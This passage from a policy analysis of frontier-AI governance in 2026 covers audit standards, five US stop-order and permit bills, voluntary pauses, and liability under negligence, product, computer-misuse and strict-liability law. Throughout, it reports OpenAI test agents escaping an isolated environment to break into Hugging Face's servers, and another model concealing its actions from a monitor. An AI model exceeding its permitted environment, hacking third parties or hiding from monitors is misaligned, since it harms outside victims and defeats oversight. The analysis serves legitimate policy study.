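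If RAISE Act 2.0 were in force and the open connection counted as a violation, the 12 days could cost the developer up to $12 million. That would be a strong reason to check network settings every day, but none of the money would go to the architect.

### Standards, independence, secrecy and cost

Critics of mandatory audits point out that nobody has agreed on what an AI safety auditor should check. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes SB 315 as requiring audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards come from financial accounting, which has had decades to decide what counts as a material error. An accountant can compare a company's books with its bank statements, but an AI auditor has no similar way to confirm that a model could never escape. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει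 διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that in September the industry still had not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation.

Supporters can reply that a legal deadline gives people a reason to write the standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI also wants international standards to supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. But companies that write the standards for their own auditors may make them easy to pass. OpenAI says the international standards it wants should not become a licensing system or a compulsory check before release, and it would let each government decide whether to put them into law.

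An auditor may also hesitate to criticise the company that pays it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315 requires screening for conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report. These rules help, but a developer still chooses its auditor and can choose a more lenient one the next year. Ball's competing certifiers would also be tempted to be lenient, which is why he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

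The shortage of experts makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Among those who worked on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, one writer now works at Anthropic, another works at Cal OES, and Ball, an adviser, is now at OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, though they don't prove bias. A state could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from fees on developers, which is how New York already funds its oversight office.

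Outside access can also create a security risk. An auditor's laptop might hold a description of an unfixed flaw in a test environment, which a thief could use to steal a model. Pathogen regulation suggests a partial solution, which is to vet people before they get access. Auditors could pass similar checks and read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises without taking copies. The public would then have to rely on the auditor's summary, so it would be worth putting into law terms like those that let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

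For small developers, the main objection is cost. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the bill's most significant duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, so SB 315 largely avoids this objection for now. Ball warns that thresholds based on models eventually cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply. A revenue test avoids this but exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Legislators could exempt such a company from audits and still require it to isolate and monitor its riskiest tests, because monitoring costs less for smaller runs, while some audit costs are fixed.

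## Permits and powers to stop development

OpenAI can cut off a training job within 35 seconds, but the US government has no power designed to make it do so, and its existing powers are poorly suited to the task. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they mainly affect customers, and the developer can keep training and testing. Five proposals circulated in Washington later that year would go further, but some would not cover a model that nobody outside the company has used.

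### Stopping release, operation or training

A government could block a model's release, so that nobody outside the company may use it. It could stop the model's operation by switching off copies already running for customers or staff. Or it could stop training, by halting a run or requiring a permit before one begins.

A power to block release would not have affected the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. Blocking the release of a model that a company wants to sell could increase the danger to outsiders for a while, because the company would probably keep testing the model until the government was satisfied, and each test is another chance for it to escape.

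An order to stop running the model would have protected Hugging Face if it had come in time. The weights would still exist, though, so someone could steal them or start the model again later. An order to stop training avoids that problem, but the government would have to decide before anyone could test what the finished model can do.

If the government does nothing, a company that needs a permit has to wait, but under a system of stop orders it can carry on. An understaffed office would therefore delay harmless research under a permit system and miss dangerous research under a system of stop orders.

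### The five federal proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

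In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill that would have given AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. They never published a text. Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the bill would also have let the government block the release of some models. Anthropic privately gave members of Congress its own draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

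Of the five, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require permission to develop a model. It would permanently ban the most powerful systems and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules in place.

| Proposal | What starts the power | Who decides | Proof needed | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
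| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary judgement for a short halt; written findings for a longer one | Covered, including in training |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened, outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that the incident occurred | Excluded in testing; uncertain in internal use |
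| Senate draft | A judgement that a model is unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in court | Unsettled | Reports mention only a power to block release |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, near-term risk of the same size as in the FRONTIER Act | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Enough to persuade the judge | Possibly covered, since the power extends to "use" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A plan to develop an advanced model | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The company must obtain authorisation | Covered before training begins |

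The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The order could last up to 45 days. To continue the halt, the Secretary would have to put the facts in writing and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding.

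The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to rule. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue the final order. No court could review the halt before the final order, except on constitutional grounds. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

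Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would fail. Anthropic's draft gives the company more protection, because it would not have to stop anything until a judge agreed. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but the Commerce Department would need evidence that is mostly held by the company. The draft partly deals with this by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

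The Senate negotiators considered putting more of the burden on developers by letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

### State laws the bills would override

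The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would all override some state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

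California could therefore no longer lower its reporting threshold to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It could probably still require a developer to notify the victim of a small break-in, because the bill's incident-reporting clause concerns reports to governments. The bill also leaves in place general laws that do not single out AI developers.

The technology industry wants one national set of rules. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. State legislators object to losing their powers, and in June, 203 from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws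 in an earlier House draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal rule. If the final bill does this, SB 53 would probably lose little, since California could keep any part that is stricter.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit other federal agencies. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under that Act, unless another law expressly refers to it. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security might lose its power to act on the gravest incidents, though it could still respond to smaller ones.

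### The Hugging Face attack under each proposal

In a CNBC interview quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu cites AI agents' unauthorised hacking of other companies as the reason to pass his bill quickly. But the bill might not cover that attack, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test.

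A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left any such environment by 8 July. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" doesn't have to take place in a controlled environment.

The bill also applies only to a company that offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If a court applied these conditions to each model separately, a new model could never qualify in its first year, and the research model would never qualify. If "such technology" means all of a company's large AI systems, OpenAI qualifies easily. The department could settle the meaning by rule, because the bill tells it to update the definition of a covered company. The bill does not tell it to change the exclusion for testing.

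The bill better covers the other model OpenAI paused in July, which had disguised its actions from a monitor. That model was in internal use, and concealment from a monitor counts as an incident even if nobody suffers a loss. Homeland Security might therefore have been able to shut down that model, which had hurt no outsider, but not the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The FRONTIER Act does not exclude tests, and the Secretary could act before any damage occurred, but only after finding a present or impending danger of catastrophe. That finding would have been hard to defend, because the agents were only seeking information about a test.

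The bill might still have alerted the government to the problem before the attack. It requires developers to report any loss of control, even one that injures no one, within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has happened. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that someone or something had taken over an internal service. If that finding was enough to suspect the agents, the report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers.

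The Secretary would then have known about the problem but would have had even less evidence of a coming catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, describes this mismatch in the bill: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

By 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role, the case for an order was stronger, but the break-in was over. An order could still have kept the research model switched off until OpenAI repaired its test environment. The bill also permits orders tied to specific safeguards, so the Secretary could have allowed testing to continue on condition that the model had no route to the internet.

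Anthropic's draft lists cyberattacks among the causes that can justify a halt, but a judge would have had to make the same prediction about deaths or a $1 billion loss. According to Baker Botts, none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused damage on that scale. This makes an order less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the test is about future risk.

Under the Senate draft, government auditors might have examined OpenAI's precautions before July. The draft's power to block releases would have been of little use, because keeping GPT-5.6 Sol from customers that month would not have stopped test copies from taking part in the attack.

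The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have allowed action earliest, before OpenAI trained the research model, if the model counted as advanced. The new department could have refused permission or required an isolated test environment. It could also have ordered a dangerous system off the internet, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. But OpenAI believed that its environment was isolated, and an inspector who relied on the company's plans might have believed it too. A permit would have protected Hugging Face only if somebody had first tried to break out of the environment and found the flaw.

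Stop orders are also too slow to prevent small, quick accidents. The architect lost her drawings within a minute, before any official could have heard of the model.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of the five proposals was law by December 2026. The House bills were in committee, and the rewritten text of the FRONTIER Act had not appeared by late November. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In November, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's proposal as an early, private draft. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

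The elections improved the prospects for regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 Senate majority. Lieu will join the House leadership as chair of the Democratic caucus, though he wanted his bill passed before then. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports growing support for the Sanders and Casar bill but doubts that moderate Democrats will accept it.

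President Trump could veto any bill Congress passes, and in September he said that existing law was already adequate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so with full attendance the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A stop order limited to emergencies seems more likely to attract Republican votes than a permit system, because both House bills on emergency powers already have Republican sponsors.

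### Voluntary pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work without waiting for Congress to act. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI also suspended most work in which its most capable models could use tools.

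These pauses had advantages. They began quickly, covered unreleased models, and followed harm far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. OpenAI also used the time to improve its monitoring, which caught the model that reached the internet on 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted.

But a third party has no say in when a voluntary pause ends. OpenAI said it would resume the work it had suspended in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It later resumed, although METR and Redwood had not verified its repairs. Hugging Face had no right to see the evidence or to object. Every day of a pause also costs the developer money while its rivals continue.

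An order under the FRONTIER Act would at least state in writing what must change before work restarts, and the government would normally publish a final order. But the bill would not give victims a role in the decision to lift an order either. Legislators could improve the bill by letting an injured company submit evidence before the Secretary lifts an order.

Companies can also easily drop a promise to pause. In its account of the superintelligence bill, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders accuses OpenAI and Meta of doing nothing meaningful to honour their promises to halt development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. The 2026 pauses weaken that accusation against OpenAI. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

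On 4 September three state legislators, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the leading AI companies to negotiate a common framework, "Mutually Agreed Pacing", that third parties would verify (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). The three, who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, proposed it because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond, but they said it should not replace government action.

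A joint framework would make pausing less of a competitive disadvantage, because rivals would have to stop too. Independent verification would also make it harder for a company to declare its own repairs adequate. Third parties would gain little, however, if the companies could set a vague standard for restarting and withdraw whenever they liked. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also violate competition law unless the government approved it.

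### The case against permits

A permit system can protect the companies it is supposed to control by making it harder for others to compete. OpenAI can afford a large staff to handle permit applications, but a start-up may not be able to. The biggest companies also have the most experts, so they are likely to help write the standards their future rivals must meet.

Spending thresholds reduce this problem. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues that the Act's thresholds let smaller companies build new technology without unnecessary red tape. The Act requires annual audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million over three years. A start-up would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor, but a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can probably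 afford an audit. The Act's emergency orders apply to frontier developers of any size, which makes sense because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large one's.

Foreign competition is a stronger objection. A US permit requirement would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to investigate the attack shows that capable models are available from abroad. Thune says Congress can guard against the gravest threats without harming America's position in the AI race. That is plausible for a 45-day halt to one model, but much less so for an open-ended pause for every advanced developer. Sanders and Casar's bill calls for international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but the US pause could begin long before other countries agreed.

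Permits also restrict free inquiry, because a researcher would need government permission to run an experiment. Society already accepts this restriction for anthrax, but the law there names the bacterium. The Sanders and Casar bill would let a cabinet secretary decide what counts as "advanced" AI and change the definition over time.

Its permanent ban is also broad. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition might cover models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A researcher could reasonably fear breaking such a law by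 accident, and some violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

The most serious objection is that a government could use permits to favour its friends. Lau and colleagues report that in November President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly before it reinstated the company's chief executive. The dispute shows how closely a president may involve himself in a technology company's affairs, although it did not concern a permit. An administration that could refuse permission to train a model might use the threat to obtain political support, or to punish a company whose chatbot criticised it.

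Written reasons, time limits and independent judges would make this kind of abuse harder. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons and time limits, and Anthropic's draft requires a judge to decide before the halt. These safeguards might leave companies better protected than they are now, when officials can improvise with export controls. They would be harder to build into a permit system, because an official who wants to harm a company can delay its application.

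The government may also lack the staff to run such a system well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work the bill would give a single new office, including writing several sets of rules within 180 days, licensing evaluators and reviewing incident reports. Examining every advanced training run would take far more people.

A narrower permit would avoid much of this trouble. It could require a developer to show an independent examiner that a model cannot reach outside computers before testing its hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The rule would apply to the July test whether or not OpenAI meant to release the model. It would not affect most research, and officials would have less room to favour one company over another because they would be judging the test environment rather than deciding who may build AI.

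## Liability to people outside the user relationship

If a developer's test goes wrong and harms a stranger, the stranger's main way to get compensation is to sue under tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with wrongs people do to one another. Tort law can reach harm before release and harm to third parties because it doesn't require a contract, a sale or a loss of at least $1 billion. For example, a driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian owes her compensation even if she never bought anything from him and his car was a prototype.

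Hugging Face is well placed to bring a test case. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, points out that the usual practical obstacles are missing, because OpenAI has identified itself, described how it weakened the models' safeguards, and can afford to pay. But The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, although he worries about attacks by AI agents whose creators are not accountable. Customers whose data leaked could still sue, as could shareholders if a breach lowered a company's value. Until someone does, lawyers can only reason from general principles and older cases.

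### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind of loss the law compensates.

The duty depends partly on whether OpenAI could have foreseen harm to outsiders. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" but expects such incidents to become more common. Mondaq, which considers the case as if it had happened in England, asks whether that makes the first escape unforeseeable and later ones foreseeable. OpenAI could argue that the harm was unforeseeable more easily in July than it could now, but even then, its models had already used strangers' logins in May, and it had isolated the test to keep the agents off the internet. A developer whose agents escape next year will find that argument even harder to make.

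Breach is harder to prove. Writing within days of OpenAI's announcement, Weil thought Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI should not have relaxed the safeguards, but he doubted that relaxing them was unreasonable, since the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. The company's later account of the warning signs supports a better argument. On 5 July its staff found that an internal service had been taken over, and they restarted the security tests only two days later. A court could decide that a reasonable company would first have found out who or what was responsible.

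OpenAI could reply that it had repaired the service and that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the agents' message board. The second point may not help much, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company.

Hugging Face might also want to rely on OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have caught the attack in time. US courts do not normally let a claimant use improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. The claimant can use the improvements to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

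Causation would be fairly simple to prove, because the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face on 11 July if OpenAI had kept the tests switched off after 5 July. OpenAI could try to share the blame with others, such as the Modal customer whose open application the agents used as a base, but it could not blame the agents' autonomy. The Indian Express explains that a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. The company can still argue that it did not cause the injury or that someone else shares responsibility.

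The kind of loss could be a bigger problem. Negligence law readily compensates injuries and damage to property, but it often excludes purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak in Los Angeles could not recover lost earnings from the gas company in negligence, because they claimed no injury or property damage. Hugging Face spent money rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, and it lost control of private data, but the agents left the original data in place. The architect whose drawings a test model deleted has a better argument that she lost property, though courts disagree about whether files count as property.

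Some of the other 2026 cases look more like ordinary carelessness. Anthropic's outside evaluator left a test connected to the internet, and Meta blames a misconfiguration by its contractor Irregular. A judge does not need to understand model alignment to see that someone should have checked the connection. Deciding whom to sue is harder. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's mistakes in the way it is for an employee's. It may still be liable for failing to choose or supervise the contractor carefully. A victim who sued only Meta would therefore have to show what Meta should have checked.

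### Product liability in the United States

Product liability lets an injured person claim against the companies that made and sold a defective product, whether or not she bought it. Gabison and Xian list three kinds of defect in US law: a bad design, an error in manufacture, and an inadequate warning. The claimant often does not have to prove carelessness. In design cases, though, courts may consider whether a safer design was available, which is close to a negligence inquiry.

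This could help people harmed by someone else's use of a released model, if courts accept that a model is a product. Gabison and Xian think software has features of both products and services, and that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. A victim of a faulty service usually has to prove that the provider failed to take reasonable care.

Claims over an unreleased model face an earlier obstacle. American product liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and OpenAI did not distribute its research model. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies that took part in the attack were OpenAI's own test copies. A carmaker is in a similar position if its prototype leaves the test track and hits a house. The homeowner can sue over the careless test, but not over the sale of a defective car, because the company hasn't sold one.

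### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles whether software is a product by defining it as one, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older products. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her case is likely. These powers would greatly help people who cannot see a developer's logs.

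Only individuals can claim for their own losses under the directive, so Hugging Face could not. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, with no minimum loss. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy are not enough on their own, so a Hugging Face user whose private file an agent merely copied would have no claim under the directive.

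Suppose the architect lives in Lisbon and kept family photographs on the same server as her drawings. The directive doesn't require anyone to have bought the model for her to claim. It excludes the drawings because they are data she uses for work, but it might cover the photographs.

Even that claim could fail, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if it has not already been placed on the market. A developer whose engineers in Dublin rely on an unreleased coding agent may have put it into service, but one that is only testing a prototype in California almost certainly has not. For the drawings, and probably the photographs, the architect would have to use ordinary national law, which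 usually requires her to prove fault. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Computer-misuse law and Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), fits Hugging Face's losses better than negligence does. A victim can sue if the intrusion cost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating it and restoring systems counts towards that amount. But the Act applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into a practice target, and nobody has suggested that the staff wanted them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

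Several agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. If a human employee had written this, it would be good evidence of an intentional intrusion. But software is not a person that can break the CFAA, and law firms cited by The Indian Express say no court has decided how to establish intent when a program causes an intrusion by itself. Hugging Face could not instead sue OpenAI under the CFAA for building the agents carelessly, because the Act rules out claims for negligent software design. According to Mondaq, the UK's Computer Misuse Act presents similar obstacles, since it refers to a "person" and requires intent for many of its offences.

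On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in a case about AI agents and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, then sued in November 2025. A lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site while the case continued.

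The appeals court lifted that order because it concluded from how Comet works that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

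McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges also said the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for civil suits, the judges worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who shop with an agent into criminals. They therefore applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

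Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the ruling may give AI developers some protection. The ruling would probably not protect OpenAI in a case like Hugging Face's, because no customer directed the July agents and they ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure before they moved through other people's. If the person who uses a tool is the one who accesses the computer, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, and the ruling may make that part of Hugging Face's case easier to prove.

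Intent is the harder part, and the judges did not have to consider it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, notes that an AI system's intent was irrelevant once the judges had decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers. The judges also said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does.

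The case is unfinished. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its suit. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that on 1 December a judge cut parts of the suit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads.

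### Employers' liability

If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired, trained and supervised him perfectly. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. In the July case, OpenAI would be liable in this way if the staff who restarted the tests were negligent. But it is not vicariously liable for what the agents did, because an AI system has no legal duties of its own to breach.

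Weil considers what would happen if legislators changed that. He compares a model to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door and breaks her arm, but not if he abandons his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were trying to succeed at the test OpenAI had set them, so they resemble the bouncer at the door, and Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable.

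The comparison produces an odd result for more dangerous models. Suppose a model picked up a goal of its own during training and breaks into a company to pursue it. Weil says its developer would probably escape vicarious liability, because the model was no longer doing its job. The developer would then be vicariously liable for harm done by a model that did its assigned work too aggressively, but not by one that had stopped working for it. An employer has some excuse when a bouncer acts on a private grudge, since it did not create the grudge, but a developer's training may well have created the model's goal.

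### Where jurors put the blame

Vicarious liability would also prevent a problem that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment with mock jurors. If jurors think an AI system is partly to blame, but the law does not let them assign it any fault, they have to give its share to someone else, and may give some of it to the victim. Under vicarious liability, the whole share would go to the company that deployed the system.

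The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and divided it again among the other three. In the last round, they saw how their percentages would affect the money each party paid or received.

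Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. In the manuscript case, one of them assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When the AI system was no longer an option, the same person assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, that change would lower the victim's compensation for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

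How common this is depends on how one expects jurors to reassign the AI system's share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 97 sets of answers that blamed the system. If the deploying company should take on that whole share, jurors wrongly shifted some of it to the victim or user in 71 sets (73%). But a juror might reasonably raise everyone's share in proportion, and the victim or user received more than a proportional increase in only 26 of 95 sets (27%). The second figure is the better evidence of a bias, because the first includes jurors who only rescaled their numbers.

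Unlike real jurors, the participants read only a short description and decided alone, without hearing evidence or arguing with one another. None of the cases involved a model being tested. In the July attack OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so jurors could shift blame from the agents only to OpenAI, Hugging Face or some other company. OpenAI's lawyers would have a reason to discuss how well Hugging Face had protected its servers. The architect, whose server was badly protected, would be more vulnerable to this tactic.

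Telling participants how the law would turn their percentages of blame into money rarely changed which side of a legal cut-off those percentages fell on. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest a narrow reform. When several parties share the blame, the victim could collect all her compensation from any of them that had deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect her if jurors shifted blame from the company to a user with no money, but not if they shifted it to her.

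### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil thinks negligence is the wrong standard for frontier AI. He explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his own research, that a claimant has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented her injury. Deciding not to build or use the system does not count. Developers hold most of the evidence, and even they cannot reliably tell whether a model will behave as they intend. A company could therefore take every precaution the industry knows, harm a stranger anyway, and not be liable to her.

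Strict liability would make the developer pay without proof of carelessness. American courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Such an activity must be uncommon, and it must create a large and foreseeable risk of physical harm that remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand and a builder whose dynamite throws rubble at you. Both must compensate you even if they took reasonable precautions.

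He argues that frontier development meets this description and that the Hugging Face attack shows why. OpenAI had rules that forbade this kind of conduct, had trained its models to follow them and had isolated the test, but the agents attacked anyway. Later evidence complicates his example, because OpenAI also missed or dismissed several warnings. The attack may have resulted from carelessness, in which case negligence law would be enough. His argument is more persuasive for a developer that has fixed those mistakes and still cannot promise that its next model will stay inside its test environment.

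A court would also have to stretch the doctrine of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Training frontier models is uncommon because few companies do it, but the July agents caused no physical harm. Even a judge who accepted that similar agents could damage a hospital might refuse to extend a rule applied to activities such as blasting with dynamite to a case about copied code.

Legislators could avoid that difficulty. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that cover conduct by an AI model that would be a tort if a human did it. If neither the user nor a company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer would be liable, however careful it was. Hacking into someone's server is a tort when a human does it, so under such a rule the architect would not have to prove what an engineer should have noticed.

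Weil also wants larger awards in cases that could easily have been much worse. A developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, so Weil would make it pay for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals that risk. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that deceives and coerces people into a drug trial. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

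Current law would not allow this award. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Weil's award is also 200 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times the harm or more are likely to be constitutional. The sum also depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If the jury put it at 0.02% instead, each participant would get $2 million. Weil accepts that the estimate is difficult, but argues that regulators have to make the same guess when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

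### A precaution worth $2 million
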